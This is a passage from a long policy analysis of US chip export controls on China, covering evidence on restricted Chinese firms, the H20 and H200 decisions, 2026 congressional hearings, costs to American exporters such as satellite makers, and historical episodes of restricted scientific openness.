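A consistent version of Huang's position is that China would manage with worse chips and do better with Nvidia's. But supporters of controls want to prevent that improvement. Patel gave the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Because an American company built it first, the company could give others time to repair the flaws. With more compute, China might have built such a model sooner. Huang replied that China already had enough compute to train one, and that researchers from both countries should discuss what not to use AI for. He also said of the chips, "of course we're going to send them compute. So what?"

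Huang treats the danger as beginning at a threshold that China has already crossed, whereas Patel thinks every additional chip increases the danger. Patel's view fits AI better because a country that can already train a dangerous model can use more chips to run more copies of it.

### What happened to restricted Chinese firms?

Economists have tested how restrictions affect the companies subject to them, mostly by studying the Entity List. American suppliers need a licence to sell controlled goods to organisations on this list. Economists usually use difference-in-differences, which compares how restricted firms changed after being added to the list with how similar unrestricted firms changed over the same period.

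Two of these studies found that restrictions spurred research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* examined publicly traded Chinese manufacturers. Being put on the Entity List raised their research intensity (usually research spending as a share of sales) by 16.58% the following year. The effect was stronger in state-owned companies, and government subsidies were one of the causes. Zhang, Lee and Lou (2025), in *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China*, studied publicly traded companies from 2017 to 2022 and found that restricted ones put more into research and applied for more patents, mainly in firms facing strong competition and high production costs.

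Other studies found harm, or at least no stimulus:

- Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) assembled the largest sample they could from Orbis, a database of company accounts. Restricted firms lost revenue, employees and assets.
- Cao, De Nicola and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling*, found that restricted firms produced fewer patents and worse ones. The damage was smaller for firms that already held many patents, and in sectors where China was technologically close to the United States.
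- Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched restricted firms with similar ones for 2015 to 2022. The restrictions did not raise research spending or research intensity.

Part of the disagreement may arise because research intensity measures research spending as a share of sales. If a firm's sales drop by 14% and its research budget stays the same, its research intensity rises by about 16%, although it is doing no more research. Albertson and colleagues found that revenue does fall, so lower sales could account for some of the 16.58% increase. This effect cannot explain the additional patent applications that Zhang and colleagues found. But subsidised firms may apply for patents of little value, and the fall in quality found by Cao and colleagues suggests that a simple count can mislead.

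The samples differ too. Both studies that found a stimulus used publicly listed companies, which are probably larger than the average restricted firm and better placed to get government money. Washington also most wants to slow down strong firms like these. A restriction that ruins small suppliers but spurs a national champion could therefore look successful on average while failing to slow the firms it was mainly meant to slow.

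Evidence from whole fields of technology also shows some harm. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell 12% to 40% in the fields Washington restricted, compared with other fields. Chinese applications abroad also fell, perhaps because companies that had hoped to sell in the United States had less reason to invent.

None of these studies directly tests Huang's claim, which is mainly about the Chinese companies that replace American suppliers. If a restricted firm loses business to another Chinese company, a difference-in-differences estimate includes that loss even though China as a whole may have lost nothing. If the restricted firm starts buying from Chinese suppliers, the estimate leaves out those suppliers' gains. Liu, Ruan and Zheng (2025) looked at share prices when Washington added Chinese firms to the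 list, in a very preliminary paper called *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect*. Those firms' American suppliers lost value and their Chinese suppliers gained value. Investors evidently expected the business to move to China, as Huang does, but share prices don't show whether it did.

Restrictions seem to hurt most of the firms they target but help some of those firms' Chinese suppliers. Nobody has measured which effect is larger for China's chip industry, and much of the data ends in 2022, when the broad chip controls had just begun.

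### The H20 and H200 decisions

US policy changed direction several times in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration barred Nvidia from selling the weakened H20 chip to China without a licence. In July the White House lifted the ban, and Huang's argument about dependence seemed to have prevailed, according to Quartz's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang backtracks*.

According to reports cited by The National (2025), China then blocked imports of the H20 while officials investigated alleged "backdoor features" that could compromise the chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In October Huang said the company had gone "from 95% market share to 0%", as Fortune (2025) reported. He was probably describing new official sales, since IDC still put Nvidia's share of the market at about a third in the first half of 2026. In December 2025 he joked at CSIS that the two governments agreed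 Nvidia should not be in China.

This episode is a problem for the dependence argument, because sales cannot create dependence if the buyer's government forbids them. Huang's defenders could answer that Beijing gave up little by refusing such a weak chip and might not refuse a better one.

Trump discussed chips with China's president, Xi Jinping, at a summit in South Korea in October 2025. The White House ruled out selling Blackwell, then Nvidia's newest generation, which its press secretary called "not something we're interested in selling", according to Combs (2025). In December, however, Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, the most powerful chip of the previous generation, if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. Officials turned this into a rule in January 2026, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).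 Under the rule, which also covered similar chips from Nvidia's competitor AMD, they would consider each application separately, with conditions on security and on supply to American customers.

Nvidia did sell some Chinese companies $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the three months to 25 October 2026. At that rate, its sales would come to just under $10 billion a year, about a fifth of the market Huang had described. Nvidia could therefore find Chinese customers for a powerful chip, but not enough to regain its former position.

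On 17 November 2026 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She gave no reason and did not rule out starting again, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This time the company itself had stopped, although it still had the government's approval to ship them.

A Chinese company planning a data centre during these nineteen months could not have known which American chips it would be able to buy a year later. That uncertainty was a good reason to choose Huawei, even if its chips were worse. Washington therefore encouraged self-reliance much as a ban would have, while still letting China buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

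### Can dependence become leverage?

A supplier has leverage if it can threaten to stop supplying and the customer believes the threat. Chips give weak leverage because they keep working for years after the sale. If Washington stopped H200 exports during a crisis, Chinese companies would keep the ones they already had and would feel the loss only as their competitors moved to newer chips. Rented compute gives much stronger leverage, since an American cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes.

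A remote off switch would make it possible to disable chips even after they are sold. Nvidia has promised its customers that its chips have no such switch, and Beijing cited fears of hidden access when it turned against the H20. Anything that made American chips more useful as leverage would therefore make China less willing to buy them. Huang now promotes Fleet Intelligence, software that helps locate chips and detect smuggling, but admits that some countries may not accept it.

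Using leverage also tends to destroy it. Washington's halt to H20 sales in April 2025 showed Beijing how quickly American supply could end, and Beijing rejected the chip soon after sales became possible again. The halt may not have caused the rejection, since Beijing had wanted self-reliance for years, but each cut-off gives China another reason to prepare for the next. But if Washington never threatens a cut-off, it gains only revenue and whatever influence comes from shared software.

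Leverage could still deter China. Beijing might avoid some hostile act for fear of losing American chips, and Washington would never have to cut off sales. That requires China to need the chips badly and to see no quick replacement, which is hard to reconcile with Huang's assurances that China has all the chips it needs.

Refusing to sell can also give a government leverage, because it can offer to relax the ban. Girishankar and Borman describe how the Trump administration eased restrictions on chips after China eased its own on rare earths, a group of metals that manufacturers need. They object to such bargains because a control that officials will trade away no longer looks like a matter of security. But the exchange shows that the United States can bargain with chips it has withheld, even if China doesn't yet depend on them.

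### The hearings of December 2026

The halt in shipments came five days after Huang resigned over an undisclosed relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation. He returned on 23 November at Trump's urging. The scandal seems to have affected policy mainly by drawing attention to Megaspeed. The Commerce Department put it and six other Southeast Asian organisations on the Entity List the day Huang returned, after reportedly delaying the step for months. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

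Members of two House committees questioned Huang in private on 1 December. According to *Willful blindness* (Curi, 2026), he repeated in his written statement that shutting out American suppliers could help Huawei grow, but accepted that national security must decide which sales the government permits. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, afterwards called Huang "very naive about the challenge we face from China".

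Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking Nvidia's chips into China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, blamed both Huang and the administration, and asked "why our government let him do that" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

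The senators asked mostly about smuggling and Huang's conduct, so they did little to test the dependence argument. The main exception came when Huang told Katie Britt, a Republican from Alabama, that older American chips should compete abroad if the government allowed it. She called this "totally unacceptable" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

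The hearings did not change the law, but they made resuming H200 sales politically harder. A White House spokesman told Newsweek that America's "most advanced chips" must go to American innovators, which left open what would happen to older ones. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report, expected more legislation and concluded that the old arrangement was "not coming back", even though Huang was returning.

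### Two scenarios for 2030

The day before the Senate hearing, the research firm Rhodium Group published *Recursive Self-Denial*, in which Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms. Counting the compute that Chinese firms rent makes the American advantage look smaller than it does when only owned compute is counted.

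In the transactional scenario, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the government enforces its controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licences for the H200. Each scenario has two possible outcomes for 2030, depending on how well China expands its own chip production.

| Policy | US advantage in 2027 | In 2030, if Chinese output grows slowly | In 2030, if it grows fast |
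|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Policy makes a large difference in 2027, because China cannot build many new factories by then. By 2030, China's own output matters about as much as policy. Under strict enforcement, Chinese firms would have 6% as much compute as the United States that year if domestic output grew slowly, and 20% if it grew fast. Under the transactional policy, they would have 20% or 33%. Fast growth would therefore raise the figure by 13 or 14 percentage points, about as much as strict enforcement would lower it.

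These figures allow a rough test of Huang's argument. If he is entirely right, strict enforcement guarantees fast growth in Chinese output and a transactional policy guarantees slow growth. The American advantage in 2030 is then fivefold under either policy, but strict enforcement gives the United States a larger advantage until then. If policy has no effect on Chinese output and that output grows slowly, strict enforcement gives the United States a 17-fold advantage instead of a fivefold one. By the catch-up formula used earlier for chip controls, that adds about six months to the American lead. If Chinese output grows fast regardless of policy, the advantage is fivefold instead of threefold, which adds about two and a half months.

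Judged only by compute, selling is not the better choice by 2030, even on assumptions that favour it. It could become the better choice later, since a Chinese industry that had grown fast would probably keep growing after 2030. Strict enforcement might also push China's industry beyond Rhodium's optimistic case. The ratios also leave out much of what Huang cares about, including Nvidia's revenue and whose chips the rest of the world uses.

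The choice also depends on which years matter most. Rhodium Group describes Anthropic and many supporters of controls as believing that recursive self-improvement could soon give the leader a decisive advantage. If they are right, a 12-fold advantage in 2027 matters more than anything that happens in 2030. They also argue that the United States can safely slow its own AI development only if China slows down too. Huang regards self-improving AI as another step in ordinary progress. On that view, the long-term contest between chip industries matters more.

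Both scenarios require the government to stop smuggling and unregulated rental, because Chinese companies have no reason to accept American terms while they can get the same compute without them. Goujon and Reynolds think the most likely outcome is a muddled policy somewhere between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and the president's advisers keep changing. They expect Beijing to keep pursuing self-reliance in the meantime.

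## What do restrictions cost the country that imposes them?

When Washington bans an export, American companies lose sales, a cost that comparisons of American and Chinese compute leave out. The "Run Faster" coalition of the 1990s feared that losing such sales would leave companies with less money for research.

### The loop from sales to research

In the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study *How Trade Restrictions with China Could End US Leadership in Semiconductors*, Varas and Varadarajan (2020) describe a "virtuous circle". Chip companies spend heavily on research, which leads to better products and more sales at higher margins, and the profits pay for more research. In 2018 American chip companies supplied 48% of the world market and put about 17% of their revenue into research, compared with 7% to 14% for companies elsewhere. Roughly 80% of the American companies' revenue came from exports,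 so the home market alone could not have paid for so much research.

Foreign sales matter because a chip costs the same to design whether the company sells a thousand or a million. American chip companies kept 62% of their revenue after paying to make the goods. At that margin, a company that loses $100 million of sales has about $62 million less for research, other expenses and profit.

How much of the loss falls on research depends on the company and its other customers:

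lost research = *S* × (1 − *r*) × *k*

A ban reduces a company's research spending by *k*(1 − *r*)*S*, where *S* is the value of the sales the ban stops, *r* is the share of that revenue the company recovers from other buyers, and *k* is the amount it cuts from research for each dollar it still loses. If a ban stops $1 billion of sales, other customers replace 60% of the revenue, and the company cuts research by 15 cents per lost dollar, it spends $60 million less on research. If the company was already turning customers away, *r* is close to 1 and the ban costs it almost nothing. Research spending also barely falls if *k* is close to zero, as it may be in a company so profitable that the extra money would have gone to shareholders.

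The formula covers only the seller. If a foreign competitor takes over the lost sales, it gains money for research and may keep the customers after the ban ends.

### Commercial satellites

American satellite makers faced all of these problems after 1999, when Congress moved commercial communications satellites to the munitions list, the State Department's list of weapons and military equipment. American companies had helped Chinese engineers investigate failed rocket launches, and many in Congress believed the help had also improved China's missiles. The change put satellites and their parts under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), so a European company that used a listed American part needed American permission to sell the finished satellite to another country or launch it from there.

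Manufacturers needed licences even for routine work, such as briefing insurers or talking to their own foreign employees. The State Department had too few staff to handle the applications. The Space Enterprise Council, part of the US Chamber of Commerce, complained in SpaceNews that approval could take several extra months, leading to lost contracts and penalties for late delivery.

Estimates of the fall in the American share of the satellite market range from 20 to 33 percentage points. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014) gives 63% of world satellite manufacturing revenue for 1996–98 and 41% for 2002–05. The industry's own association put the share at 61% in 2000 and 41% in 2005, according to Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008). A study reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* put the fall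 at 30 points in 2000 alone, to 45%, and The Space Review reported a fall from an average of 83% before 1999 to 50%. Some of these figures may count new orders and others revenue, which arrives later.

Foreign manufacturers responded to the American rules by designing satellites without American parts and advertising them as "ITAR-free". One company offered such a model so that customers could launch it on China's Long March rockets. According to The Space Review, no Chinese operator bought a satellite subject to American controls after the change. Congress had kept American satellite know-how away from China, but Chinese operators bought European satellites instead.

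American parts suppliers suffered too. By 2000, European firms had begun looking for suppliers within the European Union (Satellite Today, 2000). In 2008, an American engineer told the magazine that if the United States had been a more open supplier, nobody abroad would have developed their own radios or star trackers, the instruments a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing.

Official estimates of lost sales are smaller than the fall in market share might suggest. BIS estimated that American companies lost an average of $588 million a year in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006. CSIS calculated that the four-year total of $2.35 billion was about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only 1% of all American space revenue. For 2009 to 2012, companies and universities reported total losses of $988 million to $2 billion, or roughly $250 million to $500 million a year. These are the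 respondents' own estimates, and they may be too high because many respondents wanted looser rules. But they also leave out sales to customers who never asked for a price.

The small share of total revenue suggests that the controls did little damage to American space research overall, because the US government kept paying for so much of it. Only 9% of the companies that used the export control system told BIS they had changed their research spending because of it. One of these companies asked, "why develop products with limited customers?" The harm was concentrated among companies that depended on commercial buyers abroad.

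#### Did the controls cause the decline?

American satellite makers also had other problems. The years before 1999 are an unusually high baseline, since American companies were then building Iridium and Globalstar, two networks of dozens of satellites each. Both networks soon went bankrupt, and the telecoms crash of 2000–01 left all satellite makers with fewer customers. A weak euro also made European satellites cheaper in those years. BIS noted that earlier studies had attributed the industry's problems to growing foreign competition, uncertain government budgets and a shortage of skilled workers.

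The controls must still have caused part of the decline. Manufacturers would not have advertised satellites as ITAR-free, or paid to redesign them, unless customers cared. A weak euro also cannot explain why Chinese operators stopped buying American satellites altogether. The Space Review also called the controls a significant cause but not the only one. No study has separated the causes well enough to show how many of the lost points were due to the controls.

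The *Final Report to Congress* (2012) from the Departments of Defense and State identified two types of satellite that were not purely military and did not belong on the munitions list. Most commercial satellites returned to ordinary export control in 2014. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, had predicted in Satellite Today's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011) that looser rules would not bring the customers back, because the market share was "permanently lost". Reinsch was leading a trade group that lobbied for exports at the time, but his reasoning is sound, because a competitor that has already paid to develop its own parts has no reason to stop making them.

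The United States did return to the front of the satellite industry. SpaceX has launched thousands of its own Starlink satellites, far more than any competitor. The company succeeded with a new product, internet service from low orbit, and did not need to win back the old customers.

### Suppliers to restricted Chinese firms

Satellites are a single industry with an unusual history. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, covers many industries. It looked at American companies whose Chinese customers Washington had restricted. One of its four authors, Macchiavelli, opposed export controls in the CSIS debate.

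One study found 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when the US government put a Chinese customer of an American company on a restricted list, affecting 156 American suppliers. Over the next 20 trading days, the suppliers' shares fell by 2.5% more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion. This was a one-time loss, and it may include investors' fears of further controls.

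To measure the effects on businesses, researchers compared affected suppliers with other similarly sized American exporters to China in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after. Both groups sold to China, so the tariffs of the 2018–19 trade war should have affected them in much the same way.

| Outcome for affected suppliers | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 8.6% lower |
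| Operating profit | Lower by 25% of its average |
| Employment | 6.6% lower |
| Capital spending | No significant change |
| Bank lending | Smaller term loans, higher interest, shorter maturities |

In the three years after a listing, the suppliers did not gain a significant number of new customers in the United States or in friendly countries, which suggests that *r* was low. They also dropped Chinese customers who were not on any list, probably because they feared those customers would resell the goods to restricted firms.

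The estimated 8.6% fall in revenue is surprisingly large, because only 9.4% of the affected suppliers' customers were Chinese. If each customer bought the same amount, the suppliers would have had to lose nearly all their Chinese sales. Chinese customers may have bought more than average, or the estimate may be too high.

The study also provides little evidence about the last step of the loop, because its main estimates cover capital spending on factories and equipment but not research. Crosignani and colleagues think the companies cut staff rather than investment because their long-term prospects had not changed much. If the companies also protected research, lost sales would have hurt workers and shareholders without slowing American technology much.

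### Forecasts and what happened

The chip industry has paid for much of the work that predicts serious harm to research. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade group, commissioned the BCG study. In it, Varas and Varadarajan forecast what would happen within about five years if the 2019 restrictions stayed in place, and what would happen if Washington banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. Figures for 2024 come from ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025).

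| | 2018 | Forecast, 2019 restrictions | Forecast, complete ban | Actual, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US share of world chip sales | 48% | 40% | 30% | 50.4% |
| US chip sales | $226bn | $190bn | $143bn | $318bn |
| US research spending | $40bn | $30–35bn | $16–28bn | $56bn |

American chip companies gained market share even though Washington tightened the restrictions well beyond those of 2019. Their research spending rose by about 40%, although part of the increase may arise because BCG counted only the 20 largest companies. Sales grew, but Varas and Varadarajan had predicted a fall below the 2018 level. They did not foresee how much the rest of the world would spend on chips. Defenders of the forecast can say that sales would have grown even more without controls.

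The forecast for a complete ban remains untested. The controls covered only a narrow range of products, so American companies still sold China $77 billion worth of chips in 2024, half of the chips it bought.

ITIF modelled a complete ban again in 2025 and concluded that it would reduce research spending by about $14 billion a year, a quarter of the total. This assumes that companies find no other buyers for the $77 billion of goods (*r* = 0) and keep spending 17.7% of their revenue on research (*k* = 0.177). The forecast follows from these assumptions, so it is not evidence for them. If other buyers replaced half the revenue, the loss would be $7 billion. ITIF also modelled a milder policy that costs companies a tenth of their Chinese sales, which reduces research spending by about $1 billion.

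ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Nvidia, Intel, Qualcomm and the SIA among donors of more than $10,000. It also lists Anthropic, which supports chip controls, so the donors do not all want the same policy.

Nvidia's accounts are a better guide to the present. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Licensed sales of H200-generation chips to China made up about 2% of that. The company expects revenue of $130 billion in the following quarter without counting on sales to China, according to *Nvidia sales more than double to $115.8bn as Kress guides to $130bn* (Wraight, 2026).

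The same accounts allow a rough estimate of *k*. Nvidia's revenue for the quarter was almost $59 billion higher than a year earlier, while its operating expenses, which include research, were $3.4 billion higher. Operating expenses therefore rose by about six cents for each extra dollar of revenue. At that ratio, even if Nvidia lost the whole $50 billion-a-year Chinese market that Huang described and nobody else bought the chips, it would spend at most $3 billion a year less on research, compared with the $28.1 billion it gave its shareholders in that quarter alone.

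This ratio comes from a boom, when revenue can grow faster than a company can hire engineers. A company with falling sales might cut research much more sharply. Nvidia is also exceptional, and a company that earns thin profits on ordinary chips may have no money to spare.

### Allies, minerals and paperwork

Restrictions also harm relations with other countries. When the United States acts alone, allied companies can take the sales that American companies give up. Crosignani and colleagues found that foreign companies already supplying the restricted Chinese firms increased their revenue, especially those from US allies. They give ASML as an example.

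Such sales could be tempting. ITIF forecasts that under a complete American ban, companies in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan would gain $62 billion of the $77 billion in sales that American companies would lose. Washington would then have to ask its allies to refuse business that its own ban had created. The same problem caused repeated quarrels in CoCom. Washington can instead claim authority over foreign goods made with American parts or machines, as it has done with chips. This blocks the foreign sales for a while, but it also gives foreign companies the same reason to avoid American parts that satellite makers had.

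China can retaliate by restricting exports that other countries depend on. It refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Since April 2025, its exporters have needed a licence for each export of any of seven of these metals, including two that go into the strong magnets used in electric cars and missiles. In October 2025, Beijing added more metals and claimed control over foreign products made with Chinese rare earths, much as Washington does with chips. It suspended the October rules after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension by only two months, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

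Beijing has similarly suspended its ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers use. It imposed the ban in December 2024, the day after Washington announced its restriction on high-bandwidth memory. The suspension has been extended to 27 January 2027, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) reports that China still bans sales of dual-use goods to the American military. Retaliation can therefore weaken the armed forces that American controls are meant to protect.

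Export controls are only one reason for these measures. China imposed its rare-earth licensing rules in April 2025 during a fight over tariffs, and it might have used its control of minerals in another dispute anyway. But the threat has already influenced American policy, since the Trump administration eased some chip restrictions in return for access to rare earths.

Paperwork is a smaller burden, but it affects many companies the rules were never meant to stop. In the BIS survey of the space industry, 336 organisations said they had avoided exporting products subject to the munitions rules. One company turned down a Canadian order for magnets because it could not tell whether it needed a licence, even though the buyer said it didn't need one. A small firm said understanding the rules took more effort than the sales were worth. Universities had similar trouble. The Los Angeles Times (2000)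 reported that Stanford dropped plans to launch a student-built satellite on a Russian rocket rather than register as an arms exporter.

### When the cost is large

A restriction costs the leader most when foreign companies sell something nearly as good and the leader's companies have goods to spare. Satellites met both conditions after 1999. Memory chips could be a similar case, since ITIF expects South Korean companies to take 80% of the memory sales that American companies would lose under a complete ban. In 2020 Varas and Varadarajan found that established foreign suppliers existed for over 70% of China's chip demand, so a broad ban would mostly move sales to other countries. A longer ban creates more competitors, and they remain after it is lifted.

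Restrictions cost the country little when nobody else makes an equivalent product and other customers are waiting for it. Nvidia's best chips meet both conditions in 2026. Chipmaking machines are an intermediate case, because few companies can make them but some are Dutch or Japanese. American manufacturers lose less to these competitors if the Netherlands and Japan impose the same limits, though they still lose the Chinese sales.

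The breadth of the ban also matters. On ITIF's assumptions, halving American chip sales to China would cut research by about 12%. If technical progress slowed in proportion, it would slow by about as much as the leader's did in the earlier catch-up example, which was 13%. In that example, the lead shrank only when the restriction also sped up the follower. Lost research is therefore a weaker argument against narrow chip controls than the possibility that they speed up China's own industry.

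That could change if spending on AI fell. Nvidia would then have chips it could not sell elsewhere, and Huawei might already have taken its Chinese customers.

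## Does an open research system add more than it leaks?

Restricting research prevents some discoveries and keeps some scientists from coming to the country. These losses are harder to measure than the sales companies lose under an export ban, so economists have looked for evidence of them in patents, citations and CVs.

### The argument on each side

Advocates of openness first argue, as the Corson panel did, that research goes faster when scientists can build on each other's published work. Openness also attracts people. The National Academies committee noted that the United States produces more than 20% of the world's output with about 4% of its population, and expected the country to keep needing foreign talent.

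Students from China earned 17% of the science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded in 2020, and about 87% of such graduates have stayed in the country, according to *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022). Over 57% of doctoral candidates in computer science and mathematics are foreign-born, according to CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions*.

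Critics answer that a rival can use the results without paying for the research. In 2017 American patent officials identified more than 400 Chinese patents tied to projects under a US-China science agreement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024). China had commercialised them without commercial benefit to the United States.

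Some visiting researchers also serve the Chinese armed forces. In January 2020 the Justice Department charged Yanqing Ye, a former student at Boston University, with hiding that she was a lieutenant in the People's Liberation Army and carrying out assignments for its officers while she was at the university. She had already gone back to China, so no American court tested the charges.

Such cases cannot show how much openness adds or leaks overall. Economists have tried to estimate some of these gains and losses by studying three episodes in which a war or a government suddenly interrupted the flow of knowledge.

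### Secret patents in the Second World War

In July 1940 Congress let the US patent office order inventors to keep their applications secret. An inventor under such an order could not disclose the invention or obtain a patent, had no right of appeal, and later risked two years in prison for disobeying. The office issued about 11,200 orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. At the height of the war, it ordered secrecy for more than half of the applications in fields such as radar and cryptography. It lifted nearly all the orders on 30 November 1945.

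Gross (2022), in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, used this sudden end to measure the effects of secrecy. Because the orders ended together, inventions from early in the war had stayed secret longest, and Gross could compare long secrecy with short. Comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would have been misleading, since officials had chosen the more important inventions for secrecy. Secret applications from 1940 and 1941 waited about two and a half years longer for a patent than others in the same field, while those from 1945 waited hardly any longer.

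Among companies without wartime research contracts, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to be cited by later inventors than those filed in 1940, after allowing for field and year. Patents from the government's research contractors, who could ask permission to share an invention with military suppliers, showed no such effect. The difference came from citing inventions filed three or four years later, and then it faded. Gross concludes that a generation of follow-up inventions was lost, but that inventors did not permanently forget the ideas.

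Companies that received many secrecy orders also tended to stop patenting in the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest for small companies without a government customer. Patent records cannot show whether these companies stopped inventing or only stopped applying for patents. At the chemical company Du Pont, secrecy seems to have kept products off the market too. Its catalogues for 1944 and 1946 included almost none of the new chemical terms from secret patents, but about 10% of those from other patents.

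The orders did keep inventions out of public view. New technical words from secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945. Gross could not observe what foreign spies learned, and left out the Manhattan Project, whose secrets reached the Soviet Union despite the strictest protection of the war.

Wartime secrecy was harsher than most of today's research rules because it kept inventions from Americans as well as foreigners. A rule that keeps a Chinese student out of a laboratory still lets American scientists read each other's papers. Secrecy orders are now rare, and only about one patent application in 5,000 received one between 2005 and 2015. The House of Representatives has raised the idea of expanding them to protect "economic security". The wartime evidence is most relevant to such proposals, because the new orders would apply to commercial inventions with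 no government buyer, the kind that suffered most in the 1940s.

### Science after 1914

The First World War divided scientists into two camps. Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or invited only their own side. After the war, Allied scientists continued to boycott colleagues from Germany and its former allies.

In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) studied papers published in 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. After World War I began, citations to recent research from the enemy side fell by about 85% relative to citations to research from home. Scientists still cited the enemy's prewar papers about as often as before. They probably had not seen the newer ones, because if they had refused to cite the enemy for political reasons, citations to the older papers should have fallen too.

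Iaria and colleagues measured the damage by comparing fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on domestic research. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second, and after 1914 the biochemists' output fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists who had depended on the most-cited 1% of papers lost at least twice as much as those who had depended on the top 3% or 5%. Scientists cut off from the best foreign research also produced less work that earned Nobel nominations and introduced fewer scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

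This is a warning for a leader whose rival does good research. The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* reports that China now publishes almost twice the American share of the world's scientific articles. Americans therefore have much more to lose from a break than they did a generation ago. But a break as complete as the one in 1914 is unlikely while scientists on both sides can read most papers online.

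The comparison also provides little evidence about leads. It shows that dependent scientists lost ground to others in their own camp, but not which camp lost more. German scientists had won over 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so the Allies may have lost access to more knowledge than they withheld.

### The China Initiative

In August 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main government funder of American medical research, asked universities to look into undisclosed foreign funding. Three months later the Justice Department launched the China Initiative against economic espionage. By July 2021 the NIH inquiries had involved at least 214 scientists, and 90% of the cases concerned China. Prosecutors charged about two dozen academics under the Initiative, mostly for failing to declare Chinese ties rather than for spying. They arrested Gang Chen, an engineer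 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in January 2021 and dropped all charges a year later, after his laboratory had closed. The department ended the Initiative in early 2022.

In *The China Initiative must end*, Thorp (2022) argued that investigators had found very little evidence of anyone passing trade secrets to China. Thorp edits the *Science* journals, which depend on scientists being free to publish. Prosecutions are a poor measure of deterrence. A researcher who hides foreign funding also breaks the grant rules, even if no secret leaks.

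Several studies have measured the effects on science. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) examined American life scientists, while *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) followed research grants across science and engineering. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used CVs and publications to track students and researchers in the United States and China. *Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) looked at researchers in China.

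| Study | Who was affected | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | 35,140 US life scientists with past co-authors in China, against 78,086 with co-authors elsewhere | Papers down 2%, citations down 10% |
| Li and colleagues | 6,926 US scientists with at least three papers with Chinese colleagues, against 13,685 who worked with other countries | Federal funding down 17.5% |
| Flynn and colleagues | Ethnically Chinese researchers in the US | Output down 8–11% |
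| Aghion and colleagues | Researchers in China with US co-authors, against those with European co-authors | Citations down 6%, papers in top journals down 9% |

The American losses look real, but some of these figures probably overstate them. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China now cite American research less often, which could lower citations to American papers even if their quality hasn't changed. The lost funding presumably went to other American scientists, so the country lost less than the individuals did. The pandemic also disrupted work with China, although the decline Jia and colleagues measured began in 2019.

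Many scientists responded by changing subject. Chen moved from semiconductors to fluid dynamics. Li and colleagues found that scientists who switched topics generally lost less funding, but switching did not protect scientists who were of Asian descent, early in their careers or in sensitive fields such as nanotechnology. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, compared with 95% of the others. These shifts are some evidence for the Corson panel's 1982 warning that restrictions would drive good researchers away from the subjects that mattered most to defence.

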